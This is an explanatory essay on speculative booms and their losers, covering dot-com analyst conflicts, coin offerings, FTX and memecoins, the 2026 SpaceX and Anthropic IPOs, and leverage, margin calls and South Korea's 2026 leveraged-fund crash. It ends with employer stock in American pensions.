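In April 2003 ten large banks settled with federal and state regulators for about $1.4 billion, without admitting or denying the charges. The total included $875 million in penalties and repayment of profits, $432.5 million for independent research for their customers, and $80 million for investor education. Blodget paid $4 million and Salomon's telecommunications analyst, Jack Grubman, paid $15 million, and regulators barred both from the industry for life. The banks had to separate research from investment banking, stop basing analysts' pay on the banking business they brought in, and keep analysts out of meetings where bankers pitched for work. They also agreed to stop allotting popular IPO shares to executives of public companies.

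These rules dealt with a real abuse, but they came three years after the peak, and the settlement reserved only $387.5 million for customers. That was less than one cent for every $100 of the about $5 trillion in market value that Nasdaq companies had lost, although analysts caused only some unknown part of the losses.

### Coin offerings and reserved tokens

Crypto start-ups sold to the public without underwriters, through initial coin offerings. Founders published a "white paper" describing a project and sold tokens for it over the internet, usually in exchange for bitcoin or ether. In 2017 they raised several billion dollars this way, often before they had a working product.

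Buyers in these offerings could do very well if they sold quickly. In *Digital Tulips?* (2021), Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky found that tokens that reached an exchange opened at an average of 179% above their sale price. The average gain was still 82% when every token that never reached an exchange was counted as a total loss. But fewer than half of the projects showed any activity on Twitter four months after their sale ended. As with dot-com IPOs, those who bought after trading began were most at risk.

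Founders also reserved tokens for themselves. When the exchange Binance created its BNB token in 2017, it sold half to the public and kept 40% for the founding team and 10% for early backers. When a company reserves shares for its staff, a board and the law restrain those insiders. Token founders often promised that software would restrain them by releasing their tokens slowly. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (2019), by Shaanan Cohney, David Hoffman and colleagues, examined the code of the 50 offerings that raised the most in 2017. Many issuers had not promised to protect buyers from self-dealing by insiders, and not all who did had written the protection into their code. Some had also kept an undisclosed power to change the rules.

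By the next boom, venture funds were buying many tokens privately before the public could. Issuers then released only a small part of the supply to the market. If a project creates a billion tokens and 100 million of them trade at $10, the project appears to be worth $10 billion, though nobody has tested whether buyers would pay $10 for the rest. In May 2024, Binance's research arm calculated that about 12% of the supply of tokens launched that year, by value, was in circulation. It also calculated that holders of various tokens would become free to sell about $155 billion worth by 2030.

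Exchanges collected fees on both purchases and sales. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, took in $6.8 billion from trading in 2021, the year in which the BIS counted the most newcomers. Its trading income fell by about two-thirds in 2022. A crash therefore hurts an exchange, but the exchange still has a strong reason to keep adding tokens for people to trade.

### FTX

FTX, which Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2019, was an exchange that also issued a token called FTT. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX secretly let Alameda borrow customers' deposits of money and tokens, up to a limit of $65 billion, and exempted it from the automatic sales that other borrowers faced when their positions lost value. Alameda used the money to repay lenders, buy property and stakes in start-ups, and make political donations. It also held a great deal of FTT and used it as security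 for loans, so its apparent wealth depended on a token that FTX had created.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that about $5.8 billion of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets was FTT. Four days later the head of Binance said his company would sell its FTT. FTT's price collapsed, customers rushed to withdraw, and on 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy with about $8 billion of their money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

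Most customers later received more than 100% of their claims, but the bankruptcy court had valued those claims at prices on the day of the filing, when crypto was near its low. It valued a bitcoin at $16,871. Customers with claims of up to $50,000 received about 119% of their claims in early 2025, so someone who had kept one bitcoin on FTX got about $20,100 when a bitcoin cost about $95,000. Even after the crash of December 2026, that payment would buy only half a bitcoin. A customer who had held dollars did better, earning the equivalent of about 8% a year. Customers of the international exchange with larger claims had received 78% of their claims by the end of September 2025.

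Part of the recovery came from FTX's $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic. The bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, when investors valued Anthropic at around $18 billion.

### Memecoins

A memecoin is a token with no product or project behind it, usually named after a joke or a famous person. In January 2025, three days before his second inauguration, Donald Trump launched one called TRUMP. Two companies linked to him or his partners kept 800 million of the billion tokens, to release over three years. His wife launched her own, MELANIA, two days later. In February, President Javier Milei of Argentina promoted LIBRA, which lost more than 90% of its value within hours. In August, the musician Kanye West launched YZY.

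The gains and losses below come from analyses of blockchain records by the data firms Chainalysis (TRUMP), Nansen (LIBRA) and Bubblemaps (YZY), and by the *Financial Times* (MELANIA).

| Token | Who lost | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP, to May 2025 | About 764,000 wallets | 58 wallets made over $10 million each, $1.1 billion in all |
| MELANIA | No count | About two dozen wallets, which bought in the minutes before the announcement, made about $100 million |
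| LIBRA | 86% of some 15,400 larger traders, who lost $251 million | About 2,100 wallets made $180 million |
| YZY | More than 51,000 of about 70,000 wallets, which lost about $74 million | 11 wallets made over $1 million each |

As with bitcoin, a wallet is not necessarily one person. The creators of TRUMP also earned trading fees, whether the price rose or fell and without having to sell their reserved tokens. By May 2025, these fees had reached about $320 million, according to Chainalysis.

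### SpaceX and Anthropic

Anyone could buy shares in Amazon in May 1997, when it was less than three years old and worth $438 million. The leading AI labs stayed private for much longer. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) puts Anthropic's valuation in May 2023 at $4 billion. Private investors valued it at $965 billion by May 2026, and the IPO price six months later valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The IPO valuation was 375 times the 2023 one, though early shares rose by less because the company kept issuing new ones. Fortune reported that the venture firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion, and that the average Anthropic employee would be worth over $40 million.

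Ordinary investors missed nearly all of this gain, but they also avoided losing money on young AI companies that failed, as people had on Pets.com.

SpaceX, which has an AI division as well as a rocket business, listed first, in June 2026. It initially raised $75 billion, and its shares rose 19.2% on the first day. Existing shareholders sold nothing in that offering, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic's larger IPO followed on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83, for $93.5 billion. Only about $2 billion of this went to existing holders and the rest went to the company, so the IPO itself mainly raised money for the company and did not let many insiders cash out.

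Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, reports that the underwriters charged 0.676%, or $550 million. This was a far smaller percentage than banks charged in the dot-com boom, but the largest sum underwriters had ever earned on an IPO. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, $14.17 above the offer price, a difference of $16 billion across 1.127 billion shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought another 313 million shares privately at $83, which adds $4.4 billion. Ritter, whom Tully interviewed, estimated that Anthropic had given up a record total of roughly $20 billion by selling at $83. But this estimate depends on the first day's closing price, and within a week the shares were trading below $83.

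About 1,200 institutions asked for shares at the offer price, and more than half got none, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026). The underwriters strongly favoured American investors. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had considered reserving up to 20% for individuals. Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, said every customer who wanted shares got at least one, though they had asked for far more than it could supply.

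Everyone else had to buy at the market price, which was $111.50 at the open. By the close on 24 November it had fallen to $81.91. It then rose for at least six sessions in a row, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives the closing price on 3 December as $121.04. The table shows what happened to $1,950 invested at each price.

| | Bought at the offer, $83 | Bought at the open, $111.50 |
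|---|---|---|
| 24 November, $81.91 | $1,924 (−1%) | $1,432 (−27%) |
| 3 December, $121.04 | $2,844 (+46%) | $2,117 (+9%) |

First-day buyers who held on have made money so far, and only those who sold in the dip have realised a loss. Access to the offer price was still worth $727 to this investor on 3 December. Two weeks of prices are weak evidence of how the shares will do over several years.

*Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reports that only 22 in 10,000 self-directed investors at the fund company Vanguard bought Anthropic on the first day, compared with about 50 in 10,000 for SpaceX. The median Anthropic purchase was $1,950, and the median share of a buyer's portfolio was 1.1%. Some 2.2% of buyers put in more than half of their portfolios, or about one in 20,000 of Vanguard's self-directed investors. Vanguard is best known for cheap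 index funds and probably attracts cautious people, so customers of other brokers may have taken larger risks. Across all brokers, individuals bought and sold a record $772 million of the shares that day, but an estimate made that afternoon put their net purchases at only $50 million to $60 million.

### The end of the lock-up, and the index funds

Anthropic's non-founder directors, officers and current and former staff could sell some of their shares without waiting for a lock-up to end. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that they could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, when the price was well above the offer price. How many they sold is unknown. Some small investors had less freedom to sell. Fidelity bars clients from future IPOs for six months if they sell allotted shares within 15 days, and Robinhood may block those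 who sell within 30 days.

Other insiders can sell in stages:

| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| After the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

More shares come out of lock-up over the next year. The MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer argues that so much new supply could push the price down, though the dates are public and buyers can allow for them. Laura Casares Field and Gordon Hanka studied nearly 2,000 lock-ups that ended between 1988 and 1997, all at companies far smaller than Anthropic. They found that share prices fell by an average of only 1.5% over three days, but by more at companies with venture funding.

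Many ordinary people will buy the shares without deciding to. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, six days after the first of these releases, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares. New companies used to wait months to join, but Nasdaq and some other index providers relaxed their rules before the SpaceX IPO, and the wait can now be as short as 15 trading days. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, or about 338 million shares. That is slightly more than insiders can sell on 15 December. If the price later proves too high, pension savers will bear part of the loss.

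### False claims about the technology

Some companies attracted money by claiming to use a technology when they didn't. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-sounding names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares gained 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement of the new name, and those with little internet business gained about as much as the others. In December 2017 the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its share price nearly tripled in a day.

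A new name alone is usually legal, but a false statement about the business is not. American authorities have brought several cases over AI:

- Delphia, an investment adviser, told clients that it used their personal data in an AI system that picked investments. It had no such system, and in 2024 it paid a $225,000 penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator.
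- Presto Automation, then a listed company, said its AI had removed the need for staff to take orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in January 2025 that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. It imposed no fine, partly because the company was short of money.
- Nate, a shopping app, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors charged its founder with fraud in April 2025, alleging that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did this by hand and that the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

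The alleged victims in Nate's case were mostly venture funds, which shows that investing early doesn't protect investors from being lied to. Presto's shareholders included members of the public.

### What an issuer must tell its buyers

A company that lists in the United States must publish audited accounts and disclose its main risks, its executives' pay and when insiders may sell. If the prospectus contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. After listing, the company must report results every quarter, and its directors and senior officers must disclose most trades in its shares within two business days.

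Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances, 24 days before trading began. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the difference came from money the company had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record a larger debt, which added $72.4 billion to the net loss without any cash leaving the company. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter, as well as commitments to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing.

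Issuers of many tokens have no comparable duties. SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities, so their creators need not register them or publish accounts, though laws against fraud still apply. In the European Union, rules in force since the end of 2024 require a white paper for most tokens sold to the public and make the issuer liable if the paper is misleading, but do not require audited accounts.

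Disclosure helps only if someone reads it, and Anthropic's prospectus has more than 300 pages, 94 of them about risks. Even investors who read it can do little except sell if they dislike how the company is run. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

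### Whether early investors earned their gains

Venture investors reply that they are paid for taking risks that the public would not accept. The venture firm Correlation Ventures examined more than 21,000 American start-up investments from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65% returned less than the investors had put in, while only 4% returned at least ten times as much. FTX's shareholders, many of them professional funds, lost about $1.7 billion and ranked behind its customers for repayment. Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan found in *Private Equity Performance* (2014) that the average American venture fund beat the stock market in the 1990s but did worse than it in the 2000s. Anthropic's early backers do not represent all investors in AI laboratories, because others backed laboratories that failed.

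This is a good argument for someone who bought into Anthropic at $4 billion, when the company could easily have failed. It justifies a low price for the first buyers, but it doesn't show whether the last buyers are paying too much. It also doesn't apply to people who took hardly any risk. Ebbers received shares that banks expected to jump within hours. Blodget drew his salary whether or not his advice was right. The wallets that bought MELANIA minutes before the announcement almost certainly belonged to people who knew it was coming.

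## Borrowed money and leveraged products

Leverage means investing with borrowed money, or with a product that multiplies gains and losses. An investor who borrows part of the money for her shares can lose all her savings and still be in debt, and the lender can sell her shares on the worst day of a crash. If she pays in full, she can't lose more than she paid, and nobody can make her sell.

### How a loan ends in a forced sale

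Suppose she buys $100 of shares with $50 of her own money and $50 from her broker, who holds the shares as security. This is a margin loan. Her stake is the value of the shares, V, minus the loan, and the broker requires it to be at least 30% of V. The shares reach that limit when

(V − $50) / V = 0.30, so V = $50 / 0.70 = $71.43

At that price the broker makes a margin call, asking her for more cash. If she can't pay, the broker sells the shares (a forced liquidation), takes back the $50 it lent and leaves her with $21.43. The shares have fallen 29%, but she has lost 57% of her money. If the price later returns to $100, someone who bought without a loan has lost nothing, while she is still down $28.57.

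Sometimes a share price falls too fast for the broker to sell in time. If an investor buys $100 of shares with $50 of her own money and a $50 loan, and the shares close at $75 and open the next morning at $45, she loses her $50 and still owes $5. Forced sales also push the price down, which brings other borrowers to their margin limits. In the dot-com boom, margin loans from members of the New York Stock Exchange roughly doubled between the end of 1998 and March 2000, to about $279 billion, then fell by about half in the crash.

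### Funds that double each day's move

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund that people can buy and sell on a stock exchange like a share. A leveraged ETF aims to return a multiple, often double, of an asset's daily move. Its holders never get a margin call and can't lose more than they put in, but they can lose money on an asset that ends up where it started:

| | Asset | Fund that doubles daily moves |
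|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $100 |
| After a 20% fall | $80 | $60 |
| After a 25% rise | $100 | $90 |

A fund designed to return twice an asset's daily gain or loss can lose money even when the asset ends where it started. If the asset falls 20% one day and rises 25% the next, it is back at its original price. The fund falls 40% and then rises 50%, which takes a $100 investment to $60 and then to $90. If the asset instead rises 10% on two consecutive days, it gains 21% and the fund gains 44%, more than double. Such funds therefore do very well during a steady climb and badly once prices start to swing.

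The daily target also forces the fund's manager to trade. With $100 of investors' money, the manager needs $200 of exposure to the asset, usually through contracts with banks. After the 20% fall, the exposure is worth $160 and the investors' money $60. Doubling the next day's move requires only $120 of exposure, so the manager has to sell $40. After the 25% rise, the exposure is $150 and the investors' money $90, so the manager has to buy $30. In general, a fund with investors' money A and multiple L must trade

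L × (L − 1) × r × A

after the asset moves by r. Minder Cheng and Ananth Madhavan, who analysed these funds in 2009, pointed out that funds betting on a fall trade in the same direction. With L = −1, the formula again gives 2 × r × A. Both kinds buy after rises and sell after falls, usually near the end of the day, and so make both larger. Whether anyone notices depends on how large the funds are compared with the market.

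### Railway shares bought on deposit

In the 1840s, railway investors got leverage without taking out loans. A new company usually asked for a deposit of 5% to 10% of a share's face value and collected the rest in instalments, known as calls, while it built the line. Whoever owned the share was legally required to pay them.

An investor who has paid £5 towards a £50 share still owes £45. If other investors expect a fully paid share to be worth £60, the partly paid one should sell for about £15, three times what he paid. If they expect it to be worth £40, he owes £45 for something worth £40, and would have to pay someone £5 to take over the share and the debt.

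Andrew Odlyzko argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that the worst damage came well after share prices peaked in 1845. Spending on railway building peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, roughly 7% of national income, and shareholders had to keep paying for it as costs rose and profits disappointed. Many sold other shares to meet these calls for payment, which pushed prices down further.

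Gareth Campbell and John Turner found in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012) that experienced investors supplied most of the capital, so it was not mainly novices who faced calls for further payment on their shares. A merchant who had promised more than he owned could still go bankrupt, because the company could sue him for the money even though no broker sold his shares as the price fell.

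### Crypto futures and Terra

Crypto exchanges offered far more leverage than stockbrokers did. A future is a contract whose value follows the price of an asset, and some exchanges let customers hold bitcoin futures worth 100 times their stake. At that multiple, a 1% fall wipes out the stake, and the exchange automatically closes the position. FTX cut its limit from 101 times to 20 times in July 2021. In October 2025, exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions belonging to 1.6 million traders within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The traders' own stakes were much smaller than that total.

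Other customers unknowingly took on leverage by lending to people who used it. TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed price, in this case one dollar. Most large stablecoins are backed by dollars or government bonds, but TerraUSD depended on a second token, Luna, because holders could always swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna. Each swap created one-eightieth of a Luna when Luna's price was $80, and 100 Luna when its price was one cent.

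People held TerraUSD mainly to deposit it in Anchor, a lending service that paid about 20% a year. By May 2022, Anchor held roughly three-quarters of all TerraUSD, about $14 billion. The interest from its borrowers did not cover what it paid depositors, and a foundation set up by Terra's founders had given Anchor $450 million in February to keep the rate up.

When large holders withdrew in May, TerraUSD fell below a dollar. Other holders rushed to swap it for Luna and sell the Luna. This pushed Luna's price down, so each later swap created more Luna. The supply of Luna rose from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion tokens in about a week, and the two tokens lost some $40 billion in value. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) traced the transactions and found that wealthier investors left first and lost much less, while some small holders bought more as the price fell. Terraform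 Labs, the company behind the tokens, estimated in its bankruptcy that it would pay investors between $185 million and $442 million, around 1% of the loss. Its co-founder Do Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

### The crypto lenders

Terra's collapse ruined the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital, which had invested in Luna with borrowed money. The crypto broker Voyager had lent Three Arrows more than $650 million, much of it from customers' accounts, and failed in July 2022. Celsius failed the same month. It had promised depositors as much as 17% a year, then lent out their coins and gambled with them.

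| Company | Stopped withdrawals | What customers got back |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | June 2022 | About 65% of their claims in dollars, by August 2025 |
| Voyager | July 2022 | About 36% in 2023, and more later |
| BlockFi | November 2022 | 100% of their claims in dollars, by 2024 |
| Gemini Earn | November 2022 | The coins themselves in 2024, by then worth more than twice as much |

Celsius's customers, like FTX's, missed much of the later rise in crypto prices. Someone with one bitcoin there had a claim of about $19,900, and the first payment, in early 2024, was worth only 0.27 of a bitcoin. In January 2023 a judge ruled that $4.2 billion in 600,000 Celsius accounts belonged to the company, because customers had accepted terms that gave it ownership of their coins. Customers were therefore unsecured lenders to a speculator, with no deposit insurance, though many had thought of Celsius as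 a kind of savings bank.

### The South Korean boom of 2026

The largest documented loss by small investors in the AI boom happened in South Korea. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make the memory chips that AI data centres need, and as their shares soared, the two companies grew to make up over half of the KOSPI, the country's main share index. The index rose from about 4,300 at the start of 2026 to a peak of 9,385 in June.

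Many South Koreans already bought leveraged funds abroad, sometimes with bad results. Bloomingbit's *Crypto leveraged ETF investments… Korean retail investors' holdings halved in a month* describes one case from late 2025. The government wanted people to invest this money at home, partly because buying dollars to pay for foreign funds weakens the won. In April 2026 it changed the rules to allow leveraged funds that track a single company, and 16 products based on Samsung and SK Hynix began trading on 27 May. Regulators reviewed them in 29 days, compared with an average of 62 for an ETF, according to *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered* (Jun, 2026).

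Investors only had to take an hour-long course and deposit at least 10 million won (about $7,000), according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *From euphoria to despair, Korea reckons with stock mania's emotional toll* (2026). People were also borrowing to buy ordinary shares. Margin loans for KOSPI shares reached a record 29.8 trillion won (about $20 billion) on 24 June, about 75% more than at the start of the year.

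Investors told Reuters that leverage was the quickest way to overcome the odds against them, at a time when wealth inequality in South Korea was the widest on record. Kwon Soon-kuk, 34, who was at one point up 66%, admitted that using leverage was reckless but called it "the only way to climb the broken ladder".

Someone who can never save enough for a flat in Seoul may reasonably prefer a small chance of buying one to no chance at all. But a margin loan suits them badly, because people with no spare cash are the least able to meet a margin call and so the most likely to lose their shares before prices recover.

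In South Korea, customers can buy shares by paying 30% to 40% of the price up front and the rest within two trading days. If they miss the deadline, the broker sells the shares at the opening of the next trading day, according to *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level* (Jun, 2026). On 5 June the KOSPI fell 5.5% and brokers sold 166 billion won ($109 million) of shares this way, at least five times as much as on any other day that week. For longer loans, the shares must be worth at least 140% of the debt, so the broker in the earlier example would sell at $70. *반대매매 사고 잇따르는데…증권사 '빚투' 빗장 활짝* (윤, 2026) reports that one broker told a customer that 120% was enough and then sold the customer's shares.

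### The crash, and who had sold

The KOSPI peaked on 19 June and had fallen about 40% by 30 July, when it closed at 5,594. It then jumped 18% in one day, and Fortune (2026) reports that small investors sold a record amount of shares during that rebound. They got better prices than the day before, but many sold at a loss. On 21 August the index was still 30% below its peak, and in November it was falling again.

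Foreign investors sold a net 148.3 trillion won of South Korean shares in the first half of the year, while the country's small investors bought a net 99.2 trillion, according to 张's *从"人生最好的夏天"到"人生完蛋了"，韩国全民造富梦，一个月破灭*. Fortune reports that small investors bought about 78 trillion won in May and June alone. If both figures are right, nearly four-fifths of the money small investors put in arrived in those two months, when prices were highest.

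Reuters attributes the foreigners' selling to rebalancing, so it doesn't show that they foresaw the crash. A fund that wants to keep 2% of its money in South Korea has to sell some shares there when prices double. Foreigners who sold in January also missed most of the rise.

### How much small investors lost

Asia Business Daily's *Citi Estimates $56 Trillion Won Loss for Korean Retail Investors* reports the most widely quoted loss, an estimate of 56.3 trillion won ($38.7 billion) by Citi trading strategist Mohamed Apabhai. South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) later collected data from ten brokers and arrived at a much smaller figure.

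| | Citi | FSS |
|---|---|---|
| Products | All leveraged ETFs linked to South Korean assets | Leveraged products on single companies |
| Period | 22 June to late July | 27 May to 14 August |
| Loss | 56.3 trillion won | 6.3 trillion won |
| Of which realised | Not known | 2.3 trillion won |

金融界's *损失惨重！韩股散户惨遭去杠杆，仅杠杆ETF亏损达56.3万亿韩元！* (2026) explains that Apabhai added two numbers to get the reported total. The funds' total value fell by $33.5 billion, from a peak of $52.5 billion to $19 billion, and investors put in another $6.2 billion as it fell. (These add up to $39.7 billion, slightly more than the reported total.) Index funds accounted for $10.5 billion of the drop, so newspapers that reported the whole sum as a loss on the new single-company funds were wrong.

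Citi's method also counts lost profits as losses. One leveraged technology fund gained 764% in the first half of 2026, so someone who put in $100 in January had $864 in June. After a 70% fall, she would still have had $259, but the method would record a loss of $605. It also assigns the entire loss to South Korean small investors, although foreigners owned some of the funds.

The FSS figure is a better measure of how much of their own money people lost, but it covers only the new products. It leaves out index funds, ordinary shares, foreign funds and customers of other brokers, and it was calculated after part of the rebound. Small investors' total losses must be higher than 6.3 trillion won, but nobody knows by how much.

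The FSS data also break down the losses by age. People in their forties and fifties bore 62% of the loss, according to 노 (2026), in *삼전닉스 단일종목 ETP 개인 손실 6.3조···40·50대가 62%*. The average loss per account was about 12 million won (roughly $9,000) for people in their forties and 30 million won for those aged 70 or over, according to 金融界's *韩国散户投资杠杆ETF合计损失48亿美元* (2026). People in the older group have little time to earn that money back.

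The number of forced liquidations is much less certain. According to 张, the FSS counted more than 1.2 million accounts that had received margin calls by 13 July, and 350,000 to 460,000 that brokers had fully liquidated. 东方财富资讯君 (2026), in *韩国30多万个账户已经被券商全额强制平仓 从“白赚五年薪水”到“亏光五年存款*, gives 320,000 to 360,000 liquidated accounts and 344 billion won of forced sales in July up to the same date. That is only about 1 million won ($700) per account, so either most of these accounts were tiny or the two figures measure different things. Both sources' figures stop two weeks before the worst days of the crash.

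Some borrowers still owed their brokers money after forced sales, and the total they owed grew more than fivefold in a year, according to 이데일리's *"강제로 팔렸는데도 빚은 그대로"... 개미들 미상환액 5배 폭증* (2026).

### Equal access or limits

The regulators changed course within weeks. The head of the FSS said in June that he should have blocked the launch, and in July the head of a large fund company urged investors to "pull out of" the products, as *Asset manager's rare warning reaffirms risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs* (Park, 2026) reports. On 16 July the government stopped new listings and tripled the minimum deposit to 30 million won. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026) also lengthened the training to three hours, with a test, and required brokers to alert customers to their losses. From 19 August, new investors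 had to complete a mock trading session first.

Supporters of the funds argued that investors should have equal access to leverage. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, had asked in January why South Korea should forbid something that the Nasdaq exchange permits. Banks and rich investors can get leverage in other ways, so a ban mainly restricts small investors, and determined ones can buy such funds abroad.

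A month after the higher deposit requirement took effect, trading in the single-company funds had fallen to a nineteenth of its earlier level, but Financial News' *Targeting 'Samsung Electronics', Leverage Frenzy Crashes Over 30 Million Won Barrier* (2026) found that some of the demand had moved to index funds and foreign products. In June and July, South Koreans had already put nearly $4 billion into one American fund that triples the daily moves of chipmakers' shares. The value of their holdings rose by only $460 million over the same period, according to *Korean investors flock to leveraged US ETFs, take another hit* (Lee, 2026), so they had lost more than $3 billion.

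The case for limiting these funds is strongest where they affect people who don't own them. At their peak, leveraged ETFs linked to South Korea held $52.5 billion. If all of them doubled daily moves, a 10% fall would have forced their managers to sell about $10.5 billion of shares or equivalent contracts by the end of the day. Two companies made up half of the index, so those sales would also have hurt pension savers and anyone with a margin loan.

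In *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (Lee, 2026), Eric Balchunas, an ETF analyst at Bloomberg, thought leveraged ETFs could move prices more easily in South Korea than in larger markets, but that worldwide demand for memory-chip shares was the root cause of the boom and the crash. He is probably right on both counts, since the KOSPI had already doubled before the funds existed. It is unknown how much of the 40% fall the funds caused.

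A high deposit is a poor way to limit the harm. It keeps out people with only 10 million won, but the largest average losses fell on customers over 70, many of whom could probably afford the deposit. The government also considered capping these products at 20% of an investor's portfolio, which would limit the harm better. An investor at the cap would lose 14% of her portfolio if her fund fell 70%. The cap would be hard to enforce on people with several brokers and would not affect funds bought abroad.

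It would not restrain margin loans either. An FSS official said the industry should, in principle, manage such lending itself. In late July and August several brokers relaxed their lending limits, and total margin loans rose from 27.4 trillion won on 3 August to 32.6 trillion three weeks later, 윤 reports. Brokers had good reason to lend, because their combined profits had risen 129% in the first half of the year. In early November, as prices fell again, brokers sold another 37.9 billion won of customers' shares in one day, according to 이데일리's *"빚내서 주식했다가 망했다"…하루 만에 '379억' 강제처분* (2026).

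## What workers lost in jobs, pay and pensions

An employee of a technology company usually has far more at stake in it than an outside investor does, because she can't spread her risk across dozens of companies as an investor can. The typical Vanguard customer who bought Anthropic on its first day put about 1% of a portfolio into the shares. An employee gets her whole wage from the company, may receive part of her pay in its shares, and in the United States may also hold its shares in her pension.

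Suppose she has a pension of $100,000, with 60% of it in her employer's shares. If the shares fall 90%, the pension loses

0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

or 54% of its value, even if her other investments hold steady. The bad news that sank the shares may also cost her the job within months. An outside investor might have the same $100,000 but only 2% of it in the company:

| | Employee | Outside investor |
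|---|---|---|
| Loss on the company's shares | $54,000 | $1,800 |
| Six months without a $60,000 salary | $30,000 | None |
| Total | $84,000 | $1,800 |

This extra risk doesn't raise the return she can expect. Purcell (2003) points out in *Employer Stock in Retirement Plans*, a report for the US Congress, that whatever return she expects from one company's shares, some mix of investments offers the same expected return with less risk.

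### Employer shares in American pensions

In a traditional American pension, the employer promises a fixed income in retirement and must make up any shortfall. Federal law lets such a plan hold at most 10% of its assets in the employer's own securities. In a 401(k), each worker has an account and bears any losses, and the law sets no such limit. Membership of 401(k)s and similar plans rose from 17 million in 1979 to 50 million in 1998.

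Purcell examined 278 companies and found that the employer's shares made up 38% of the average plan. Investment advisers usually recommend holding no more than 10% to 20% in any one company. The proportion across all 401(k) plans was lower, about 19%, because most did not offer the employer's shares. But the economist Olivia Mitchell estimated that about five million people had more than 60% of their accounts in company shares, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Post-Enron Pension Reform Aims to Educate and Protect Employees*.

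Booms made workers' retirement plans more dependent on their employer's shares. Purcell found that plans held more company stock when the employer's shares had recently beaten the S&P 500. Shlomo Benartzi reported a similar pattern in 2001. Workers put about 40% of their own contributions into company stock at the companies whose shares had done best over ten years, compared with 10% at those whose shares had done worst. The shares that workers favoured did no better than the others afterwards.

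Enron, an energy company that had started trading space on fibre-optic networks, is the best-known case. Its shares reached about $90 in August 2000, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron matched its workers' pension contributions with its own shares, which they could not sell until they were 50, according to CNN Money's *401(k)s, post-Enron* (2006). Many workers also bought Enron shares with their own contributions. Testimony to the U.S. Senate put Enron stock at 62% of the plan at the end of 2000, while EBRI's *Employer-Employee Relations Hearing on Enron and Beyond* gives 57.73%. The shares lost about 99% of their value in 2001, so on either figure the plan lost more than half its money. Enron dismissed about 4,000 people the day after it filed for bankruptcy.

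Enron also froze the plan for about two weeks that autumn while it changed administrators, and workers could not sell as the share price fell from about $14 to $10. The freeze caused outrage, but the ban on selling before age 50 probably cost workers much more, because the shares had already lost more than four-fifths of their value before the freeze began. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, faced no such ban and sold more than $70 million of his shares back to the company in 2001.

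The telecommunications company WorldCom had about a third of its pension plan in its own stock at the end of 2000. It announced 17,000 job cuts in June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy in July. Lucent, which made telephone equipment and had lent heavily to its customers, survived. But its workers sued after the company stock in their 401(k)s lost about $900 million in value (CNN Money, *Company stock slams 401(k)s*, 2001). Lucent's workforce fell from more than 150,000 in 1999 to about 35,000 in 2003, although many of those who left went to companies it spun off.

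Congress responded in 2002 with a law that made companies give 30 days' notice of a freeze and barred executives from trading during one. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 gave workers at listed companies the right to sell employer shares bought with their own contributions at any time and, after three years' service, to sell shares the employer had contributed. Plans must offer at least three other investments and warn members that holding more than 20% of their savings in one company may be risky.

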